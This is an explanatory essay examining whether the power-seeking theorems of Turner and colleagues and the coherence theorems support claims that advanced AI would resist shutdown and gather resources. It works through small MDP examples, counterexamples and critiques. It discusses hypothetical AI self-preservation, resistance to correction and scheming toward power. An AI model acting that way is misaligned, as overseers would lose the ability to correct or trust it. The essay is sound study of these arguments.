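# From valid theorems to claims about AI: the power-seeking and coherence results

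## How can a correct proof support a misleading claim?

Two families of mathematical results are often used to argue that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Power-seeking theorems concern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They show that in certain environments, for most ways of assigning the rewards, the best course of action keeps many options open. Coherence theorems come from economics and decision theory, and people cite them for the claim that an agent must maximise a quantity called expected utility or else lose out through a series of bad trades. Writers on AI risk have concluded from results like these that capable machines will resist shutdown and gather resources. Much of the disagreement is about whether theorems about mathematical objects support that conclusion about machines.

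A theorem states that if certain assumptions hold, a conclusion follows. A correct proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold of anything real. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1921) wrote of mathematical propositions that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". To apply Euclid's theorems about points and lines to planks, a carpenter needs the further claim that solid bodies fit together the way Euclidean bodies do. That is a claim about physics, and only experience can support it. Einstein credited the distinction between the theorems and the physical claim with making the theory of relativity possible, since rigid rods do not obey Euclidean geometry in a rotating frame of reference. The carpenter's further claim is an example of a bridging premise, which connects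 a theorem's formal terms or assumptions to a real system and is not part of the proof.

Suppose that coin flips are independent and that each has probability one half of landing heads. Then 100 flips will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time, and the chance of no heads at all is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The experimenter in *How to create an unfair coin and prove it with math* used pliers to give seven coins different bends, then flipped each 100 times and got 53, 55, 49, 41, 39, 27 and 0 heads. Ben Motz did much the same with another set of progressively bent coins, and *Bent Coins for a Twisted Mind* (2017) reports that the most sharply bent ones do not land heads half the time. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the coin that gave no heads, because that coin's chance of heads was nowhere near one half.

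Although the first three coins were gently bent, their results of 53, 55 and 49 are just what the theorem leads one to expect. The experimenter wasn't confident that a coin was biased until the fourth, which was bent almost ninety degrees. So when an assumption is false, one also has to ask how false it is and how much that changes the conclusion. When people objected that no real body is perfectly rigid, Einstein similarly replied that a physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod accurately enough for it to stand in for a rigid one.

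Even flips of an ordinary coin can satisfy the assumption of even odds, as far as anyone can tell, while slightly violating the assumption of independence. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 flips from 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time. The flippers began each flip from the side on which the last one had landed, so each result leaned slightly towards the one before it.

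### Arguments about machines that did not exist

Alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, relies on theorems because nobody could study the systems of most concern experimentally when the field's central arguments took shape. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three ways to predict what an unbuilt superintelligence would do: from what its designers want and are able to build in, from the human mind it copies (if it copies one), and from reasons that would apply to an agent with almost any goal. The third method requires no knowledge of the particular machine, and a theorem about a whole class of agents is an attractive way to make those reasons precise.

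The informal arguments came first. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) made the case with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so shutdown scores very badly by its own measure, and it will act to prevent shutdown if it can foresee it. It will also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with chess, as with almost everything else.

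Omohundro treated the robot as a consistent maximiser because of an "expected utility theorem", which he took to show that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation, meaning it could lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Agents lose out to rivals or natural selection only through inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. But Omohundro argued that a machine able to examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible vulnerability and remove it, unless doing so took too many resources.

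Bostrom, a philosopher, named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it the wording that later authors quote. It holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, including survival and resources. In Bostrom's version, an agent has reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence, because its goal lies in the future and is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still there to work on it. He argued that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32, so long as no other action had higher expected utility.

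Bostrom and Omohundro disagree about exploitation. Bostrom considered "Dutch book" arguments, which show that a clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He did not think this gave agents a strong general reason to make their beliefs consistent. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing it. Omohundro partly concedes this in his proviso about expense. How far a machine would go in making itself consistent therefore depends on how much effort that takes and on who is trying to exploit it, and no theorem establishes either.

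Other critics thought that the whole line of reasoning attributed human ambitions to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* partly to answer that charge, by proving a result about optimal behaviour that does not rely on human psychology. One intended use was reasoning about "future RL [reinforcement learning] agents, whose details are unknown".

### The working vocabulary

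The power-seeking results are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model a task as states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a state might consist of the room it is in and its battery charge, and the actions might be going through a door or returning to the dock. The rules give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action), such as 2 for reaching a dusty kitchen and 1 for reaching a slightly dusty hall. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, such as "below one-fifth charge, go to the dock; otherwise, go to the kitchen".

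Discounting makes later rewards count for less, much as a person might take £90 today over £100 next year. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that the total is

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + γ³r<sub>3</sub> + …

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can have either 1 point now or 2 points three steps from now. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the delayed points are worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, so waiting is better. If γ is 0.5, they are worth only 0.25, so it is better to take the 1 point now. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in total discounted reward, so which policy is optimal depends on both the reward function and γ. The definition doesn't cover how a machine might come to have that policy.

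The coherence results start from preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, and extend them to lotteries, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines as probability distributions over outcomes. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between arriving dry and arriving soaked. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose arriving dry with free hands has utility 10, arriving dry with an umbrella 8, and arriving soaked 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, going without the umbrella has expected utility 7, so taking it is better. If the chance is 10%, going without has expected utility 9 and is the better choice. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices maximise expected utility under some assignment of utilities, even if the agent never calculates them.

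### Five places where the step can fail

The formal object in a proof may not match the real one. Cryptographers have long experience of this, because other people attack the protocols they prove theorems about. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, give an example from Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that one of Bluetooth's methods for pairing two devices was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. During pairing, each device sends the other a point with two coordinates. In Lindell's proof the devices check the whole point, but in the real protocol they check only one coordinate, and the attack tampers with the other. In AI, there is a comparable gap between an optimal policy, which is the exact solution of a maximisation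 problem, and the policy that training produces. Turner and colleagues left that gap to future work.

An assumption may be false of the system, as it was of the sharply bent coins. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) traces a flaw in Wi-Fi security to such an assumption. Researchers had proved that the stage which agrees on a secret key was secure, and that the encryption stage was secure provided that certain values never repeated. Apparently nobody had looked closely at the two stages together, where the first could cause those values to repeat. In the theory of rational agents, the suspect assumption is often unlimited computing power. Levine calls it a "serious drawback" of the classical picture that agents must update their beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) gives that name to economic models whose assumptions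 have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to the economy without enough criticism.

A result that holds for most possible cases may not hold for most cases that actually occur. Only about one in a thousand of the nearly twelve million possible five-letter strings is an English word, yet almost every five-letter string on a printed page is a word, because writers do not pick strings at random. When Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they mean that the action is optimal for most reward functions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that what matters is whether a means such as gathering resources serves the goals that future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They make the same objection to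 Gallow, a sceptic whose negative results on instrumental convergence assume that an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

A formal term may mean less than the ordinary word it borrows. In the work of Turner and colleagues, POWER is the normalised average optimal value attainable from a state, taken over a distribution of reward functions. A vacuum cleaner in a hall with four open doors will usually have more POWER than the same machine shut in a cupboard, but this doesn't give it power over people. Bostrom had a similar worry about Omohundro's word "drives", which suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. Nobody would describe an ordinary person as having a drive to fill out a tax return, however many goals that serves. The word "proof" can also mislead, and Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" in their own field because outsiders tend to treat a proved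 theorem as something to accept without question.

People may also draw a stronger conclusion than the one that was proved. Levine imagines a software tool that produces a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. This can easily happen in arguments about AI. Bales and colleagues break the case for catastrophe into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would succeed in getting it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. A theorem about optimal policies bears only on the first, and Turner and colleagues expressly make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. Bostrom limited his thesis too, writing that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent means, but not which particular actions it will take to get them.

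A failure in one of these places means that the theorem does not support the claim, but the claim may still be true. Suppose someone had predicted that the third bent coin would land heads about half the time because all coins are perfectly flat. The reasoning would have been bad but the prediction right, since the coin gave 49 heads in 100 tosses. Dangerous behaviour in AI could likewise have causes that neither family of theorems addresses. For example, Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of seeking power, in which case the problem would not depend on instrumental convergence.

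## What does the theorem on optimal policies and power prove?

Turner and colleagues published their paper on optimal policies at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, having extended it a lot since 2019. The paper contains several theorems, though people often speak of a single power-seeking theorem. One is that states that offer more options have more POWER. Another is that actions that keep options open tend to be optimal. A third concerns agents that hardly discount the future, and the claim about shutdown is a corollary of it.

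An environment with five states is enough to show how they work. A robot vacuum cleaner begins at a start state, where it can go left or right. Left takes it to A, where it switches off for good. Right takes it to a fork, where it can enter either room B or room C. The door of each room locks behind it, so it stays there forever.

### Options as lists of visits

How much reward a policy earns depends on which states it visits and when. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a policy by listing how often it visits each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ<sup>t</sup> of a visit. This list is the policy's discounted visit distribution:

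f = e(s<sub>0</sub>) + γe(s<sub>1</sub>) + γ²e(s<sub>2</sub>) + …

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t, and e(s) is a list with 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. If moves are random, the list instead contains the probability of being in each state.

With γ = 0.9, going left gives one visit to the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 9 visits, to A. Going right and then to B gives one visit to the start, 0.9 to the fork and 8.1 to B. Both totals are 10, because the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. A policy's value is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. Suppose A has reward 0.5, B has 0.7 and the other states have 0. Then going left has value 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and going to B has value 8.1 × 0.7 = 5.67, so right is better. If γ is 0.5, going left gives one visit to A and going right gives half a visit to B, so left is better, by 0.5 to 0.35.

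F(s) is the set of visit distributions that some policy can produce from state s. When s is the start state, F(s) has three members, one for each place the robot can end up. It has two members at the fork and one at A. F(s) depends only on how the states connect, not on the rewards, so it describes an agent's options without assuming anything about its goals.

### The definition of POWER

Filan (2021), who interviewed Turner for a podcast, described his research as a study of AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. In the theorems, each reward function R stands for a goal. V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, meaning the most discounted reward that any policy can earn from there. Averaging it over many reward functions shows how well placed an agent would be if it might have any of those goals. POWER is this average with two corrections:

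POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The remaining rewards all come at least one step later, so they share a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Without this factor, a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, even though the agent is no better placed in the second case. After these adjustments, POWER is the best reward per step that the agent can get from the next step onwards, averaged over goals.

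Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At A, V* is r<sub>A</sub>/(1 − γ), where r<sub>A</sub> is A's reward. Subtracting r<sub>A</sub> leaves γr<sub>A</sub>/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ then gives r<sub>A</sub>, which is 1/2 on average. So POWER is 1/2 after going left, whatever the value of γ. At the fork, the same steps give the larger of B's and C's rewards, because the agent can choose between them. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3 after going right, again for any γ.

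An option adds less to POWER when the agent can use it only some of the time. Turner and colleagues consider a state in which the agent can stay, or from which it can go back and forth to a second state where it can't stay. As γ approaches 1, the first state's POWER approaches 7/12, which lies between 1/2 and 2/3, because the agent can be in the second state only every other step, however good that state is. In a deterministic world, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues preferred POWER, partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and doesn't account for γ.

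One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. A vacuum cleaner that goes to the fork is therefore seeking POWER. But POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gave 1 to being switched off and 0 to everything else, A would have the most POWER. So no theorem can show that the fork has more POWER than A under every distribution, which is why the results are about "most" of them.

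### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by shuffling which states get which rewards. A reward function that gives five states five different rewards has an orbit of 120 functions, while one that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other four has an orbit of only five.

Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters. A reward function votes for right if right is optimal for it and left isn't, and for left if the reverse is true. If both are optimal, it doesn't count. Right is optimal "for most reward functions" if it gets at least as many votes as left in every orbit.

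With very little discounting, the rewards at the start and the fork hardly matter, because the robot passes through each only once and then spends for ever at A, B or C. Let the rewards there be 1, 2 and 3 in some order:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Optimal | Optimal after swapping A's and B's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left | right |
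| 2 | 3 | 1 | right | left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right | left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right | right |

Right is optimal under four of the six orderings. If the orbit also shuffles the rewards of the start and the fork, right is optimal under 80 of the 120 orderings. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so the result would be the same if the highest reward were 1,000 instead of 3.

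This definition of "most" is weaker than the ordinary meaning. A tie satisfies it, even one in which no member of the orbit favors either side, as when every state has the same reward and every policy is therefore optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separately that the opposite tendency does not hold if the larger set of options includes an extra one that is uniquely optimal for some reward function. The comparisons also hold only in pairs, because the members of an orbit that rank the first state above the second need not be those that rank the second above the third.

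Turner and colleagues extend the definition from single reward functions to distributions by shuffling the whole distribution. When the rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has one member and the result applies to it directly. Otherwise, the definition counts each member of an orbit equally, although they acknowledge that some may be more likely to occur in practice.

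### Why the larger set of options wins

The last column of the table shows the idea of the proof. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each case in which left wins into a case in which right wins, and no two cases turn into the same one. Right must therefore win at least as often as left. Here it wins two more cases than left, the two in which C has the highest reward.

To use this idea in other environments, Turner and colleagues say that one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest alone, turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set. Doing the same swap twice must restore the original arrangement, because the proof goes from a reward function to its swapped version and back. For some purposes, one can leave out options that are not the unique best for any reward function. For example, if the robot could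 stay in either of two rooms, going back and forth between them would never be better than staying in the better one.

To see the two main results in their strongest form, suppose that left leads to A through a corridor, so that all three endings are two steps away. If we swap the corridor with the fork, and A with B, then "start, corridor, then A for ever" becomes "start, fork, then B for ever", which is one of the options on the right. The right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones, plus the route to C.

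The first result is that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of reward functions, whatever the discount factor. So the fork has at least as much POWER as the corridor for most distributions.

The second result compares two actions, which I'll call the wider and the narrower one. If the options after the wider action contain a copy of those after the narrower one, the wider action is optimal for most reward functions, again at every discount factor. The result also requires that the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them (or an action with identical effects). Suppose left is strictly better under some reward function. After the swap, going to B earns what going to A used to earn, and vice versa, so right is now better.

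Without the corridor, the second result no longer applies. Going left visits only two states, the start and A, while going right always visits three, and relabelling the states cannot change how many are visited. This matters when the agent discounts steeply. Let γ be 0.5 and let the five rewards be −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000. Left is then optimal for 70 members of the orbit and right for only 50. After the start, a robot that goes left receives only A's reward, but a robot that goes right receives the fork's as well as B's or C's, and either can make the total very low. With independent uniform rewards, by contrast, the probability that right is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6, which is more than a half for every γ above 0.

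So a delay of a single step can break the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the results for every discount factor need "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

### Little discounting and shutdown

The third result is easier to apply because, as γ approaches 1, only the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run matters. Each way of dividing that time is a long-run pattern, such as staying in B for ever or splitting the time equally between two rooms. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions the best average reward is at least as likely to come from the larger set. The theorem requires that the other patterns worth considering share no states with the ones being compared. In the original example, without the corridor, the set {B, C} contains a copy of {A}, and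 going right is best under four of the six orderings.

The corollary concerns states in which an agent can stay forever. If an agent can reach at least two of them for certain, then for any given one, policies that maximise average reward will end up elsewhere under most reward functions. With three or more, the opposite tendency, to end up in that given state, does not hold. Models of a task usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. To end up elsewhere, the agent must never enter it, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. By contrast, a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay on that exact spot forever, but it may well pass through it.

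The paper illustrates the corollary with the video game Pac-Man. If the player is about to run into a ghost on the left, going left leads to a "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. The corollary then implies that most reward functions favour not going left. Most of these reward functions are unrelated to the game's score, since they assign rewards to arbitrary configurations of the maze.

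The proof doesn't depend on what shutdown is. The robot with three endings avoids A under four of the six orderings, but the same is true of B and of C. Being switched off differs from being locked in the kitchen only in that it is the sole ending on the left, while the kitchen is one of two on the right. If there were ten such endings with ten different rewards, and shutdown were one of them, it would be the best ending for a tenth of the orbit. The general result guarantees only that at least as many reward functions in the orbit favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown, without giving the fraction. Turner and colleagues leave open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates a stronger tendency than one with a single swap.

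In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) states the results more simply and leaves out the corollary because of the mathematics it requires. He instead applies the second result to shutdown and concludes that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. But in the environment he borrows from the paper, shutdown is one step from the start, while the nearest other state where the agent can settle is two steps away, so the copy condition fails, as it does without the corridor. Turner and colleagues prove their general result about shutdown only for agents that maximise average reward.

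### Which environments and agents the results cover

The theorems are about environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always knows its current state. A real vacuum cleaner that can't see behind the sofa doesn't always know its current state. In follow-up work, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

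POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent actually knows. Their example has five endings, two of which are reached through two particular actions out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has POWER of 1/2 in this second sense. Once it has found the three easy endings, it has 3/4, and if it could solve the whole environment, it would have 5/6. The main theorems use the original definition.

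The results do not cover competition for resources either. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources.

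### Ofer's counterexamples

In online discussions of the paper, a commenter named Ofer raised several awkward environments with Turner, including a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five positions. At each of the first four the car can stay or drive on, and the fifth amounts to shutdown. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first position and 4/5 at the second, because the car can't go back. Staying at the first position therefore seeks more POWER than driving on. But for four-fifths of reward functions the best position is further on, so driving on is usually optimal. Driving on is also optimal for three-quarters of reward functions at the second position and two-thirds at the third.

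Turner replied that the street does not meet the conditions of the theorem. The outcomes available after staying include all those available after driving on, whereas the theorem about average reward requires two sets that don't overlap. He added that most policies that maximise average reward still avoid the last position, which is the best one for only a fifth of reward functions. Both of them are right, because the street refutes the general claim that optimal policies seek POWER at every step, but not the theorem. The final paper contains a similar example, in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

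This kind of overlap is common wherever an agent can undo what it does. If the robot can walk freely between the hall and the cupboard, the same long-run outcomes are available from both. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states lead to each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For patient agents, the results are therefore most informative about choices that can't be reversed.

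Breaking a vase is one such choice. An early wording of the paper suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase, because a robot can break an intact vase later but can't mend a broken one. Ofer objected that swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state pairs each reward function that favours keeping the vase with one that favours breaking it. Turner answered that he meant only that the robot tends not to break it immediately, and the final paper includes the word "immediately". With little discounting, Ofer is right about the final outcome, since as many reward functions favour a broken vase as an intact one. Turner's narrower claim also holds, because a robot that waits can still bring about either outcome.

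Ofer's objection about randomness is more serious. The corollary requires that the agent can reach particular states with certainty and stay there. Each "game over" state in Pac-Man records the final positions of everything on the screen, so if even one ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee reaching a particular one. The corollary then doesn't apply, even if it seems obvious that a player who stays alive can do more. Turner and colleagues concede in the final paper that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of options that are "almost similar" to future work. The swap can still work with some kinds of randomness. It would work, for example, if left led to A<sub>1</sub> or A<sub>2</sub> on the toss of a coin and the fork offered a choice between two such coin tosses. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so an environment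 that violates them may still have the tendency.

The last objection, from Ofer, concerns how one describes the environment. Suppose each state's description includes a log of every action the agent has taken. No two histories then lead to the same state, and if the agent always has the same number of actions, every branch contains equally many possibilities. In the example with three endings, suppose the robot has two buttons and the log records which one it presses second, even after it has gone left and switched off. A splits into A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, so there are two endings on each side, and right is optimal under exactly half of the orderings. Ofer argued that the real world may already contain such a log, since the past actions are implicit in the present state of any deterministic world whose history can be reconstructed from that state.

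Turner agreed that POWER would then be equal everywhere under independent rewards, and that most goals defined over such states would not favour staying alive. He replied that the goals people want to give machines are more structured and rarely depend on a log of button presses. He also thought the log was unlike an ordinary record, such as a security video, because it would have to keep registering the agent's choices after the agent had been destroyed. The objection is consistent with the theorem, which predicts a tie when each side contains a copy of the other. But whether an environment has the required asymmetry depends on which differences count as differences between states.

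Thorstad extends this point with an invented place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small example, replacing A with three dreams is enough to make left optimal under three-fifths of the orderings. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent might well see all the dreams as much the same and value them alike. In that case, he argues, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and the original argument about shutdown has the same problem.

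## Does a result about most reward functions predict a trained system?

In the abstract of a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) used the theorems to predict that an intelligent agent, once deployed, "would very probably resist correction". Turner reasoned that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and that most goals an agent might have conflict with human ones. But the theorems count reward functions within an orbit, and don't give the probability that anyone will build a machine with one reward function rather than another.

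To get from the count to a claim about a real machine, one needs at least four bridging premises:

1. The machine's situation meets the conditions of the theorem, or comes close enough.
2. The reward function behind the machine's behaviour is a typical member of its orbit. If two-thirds of the orbit favours avoiding shutdown, then so do about two-thirds of the machines that people might train.
3. The machine behaves as an optimal policy for that reward function would.
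4. The machine can foresee an attempt to switch it off and is able to prevent it.

Ofer's counterexamples were about the first premise, and the fourth depends on how capable the machine is and how well people guard the switch. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises, whose meaning depends on what "reward function" refers to. If it is the signal engineers use in training, the second premise is about what engineers choose and the third is about what training with that signal produces. If it is the goal the machine ends up with, the second premise is about training and the third is about how well the machine pursues its goal.

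### Counting goals and predicting them

In the example of the vacuum cleaner with three endings, going right, which avoids shutdown at A, is optimal under four of the six orderings of the rewards. Suppose that training yields a goal that ranks A highest 90% of the time. The robot then goes left 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof counts each ordering once, whereas this training process produces each of the two orderings that rank A highest 45% of the time and each of the other four only 2.5% of the time.

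The second premise is stronger than it needs to be. The robot will probably go right as long as training ranks A highest less than half the time, and an even spread over the orderings ranks it highest only a third of the time. The more endings there are, the more strongly training must favour shutdown to overturn the count. If shutdown is one of n endings that are equally likely to rank highest, the odds in its favour start at 1 to n − 1. Raising them to 9 to 1 means multiplying them by 9(n − 1), which is 18 for three endings, 81 for ten and about nine million for a million, though nine million is only about 23 doublings.

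Training could also push the other way. A company that wants clean floors will reward its robot for time spent in dusty rooms, not for being switched off. Such goals might rank A highest only 1% of the time, and the robot would then avoid shutdown far more often than the orbit suggests. A critic who points out that engineers don't choose reward functions at random therefore also needs to know which way their choices lean.

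### From useful to catastrophic

Even if most trained systems did avoid shutdown, Thorstad thinks that the argument for catastrophe would need a much stronger claim. He separates three claims that people tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as survival or resources, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in his wording of the instrumental convergence thesis, and several later authors state only Goal Realization.

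Thorstad objects to that inference because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His objection works better against the informal arguments than against the theorem. In a Markov decision process, the reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so if the agent has scruples about robbery, the function assigns low rewards to states in which it has robbed someone. If avoiding shutdown is the only optimal course under that function, an optimal agent will avoid shutdown. When applied to the theorem, the bank robbery example is therefore an objection to the second premise, because it raises the question of how often training produces goals that include such scruples.

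The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder to defend because power-seeking comes in degrees, which the theorem does not address. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. Under the theorem, a vacuum cleaner that goes to the fork instead of switching off already counts as power-seeking.

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", or arguing for a different premise from the one in dispute. He works from a version of the case for catastrophe by Joe Carlsmith, who writes on existential risk from AI. In one step of that case, some badly aligned systems seek power over humans. In the next, the problem grows until humanity has lost all its power. A result about shutdown supports the later step by answering the objection that people could just switch such systems off, but it doesn't show that systems would seek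 power over humans.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can. He cites Gallow's reply that disempowering humans may close off options, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is to argue from POWER itself. But high POWER only means that an agent is in a good position to achieve its goals, whether those are to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he adds that an agent could seek power in this sense by shutting itself down, if it thought that was best.

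The charge of premise shifting is fair as far as human disempowerment goes, but Thorstad reads the shutdown result more narrowly than necessary, as a claim about agents whose goals would already lead to catastrophe. The theorem also covers harmless goals, and Turner's thesis addresses correcting agents as well as deactivating them. If a machine with a slightly wrong goal resists correction, that is a problem even if the goal is as harmless as vacuuming.

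### Swapped values and actual agents

Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, and argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept that most agents would settle in a big enough Dreamland, then the danger has an easy technical fix, which is to teach machines about Dreamland and let them stay there. They could answer, more plausibly, that a clever agent would value all the dreams alike. But then they need an account of which states an agent would treat as different, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

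His last objection is to the idea of an orbit. Suppose an agent assigns 3 to being shut down, 2 to each of two states in a room on the left, 1 to each of two states in a room on the right, and 0 to everything else. It will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 2s produces an agent that prefers the room on the left. But the first agent acts on its own values, so we can't predict its behaviour from what it would do with swapped ones. Supposing that the agent is unsure of its reward function doesn't help either, because, as Thorstad points out, it would already have taken that uncertainty into account when choosing.

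The count could still matter if an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because a small change in its design or training would have given it one of the many swapped sets of values. Thorstad replies with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have reversed those numbers. With blackmail and murder as further options, three-quarters of the possible orderings put a crime at the top, but that hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

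The example works because everyone knows roughly how human upbringing turns out. For machines, Thorstad relies partly on language models' answers. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, for moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would take one crude instruction literally, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would behave with real power, because describing the right action in a hypothetical case is much easier than taking it.

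### Why networks don't just memorise

One can test whether training picks things in proportion to their number without knowing anything about superintelligence. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. They were disputing an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. Carlsmith had argued that many different goals could lead a system to scheme and still score well in training, whereas a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals, so there are "more" schemers for training to find.

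Belrose and Pope compare this to overfitting, where a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that has learned the real pattern must give particular answers on new examples, while an overfitted one can give almost any answers. By Carlsmith's reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitted networks.

They consider a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions assign a sum to every pair. The network was trained on only 992 pairs. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all of those right, and roughly one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup> of these functions also gets more than half of the other pairs right. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they weren't trained on.

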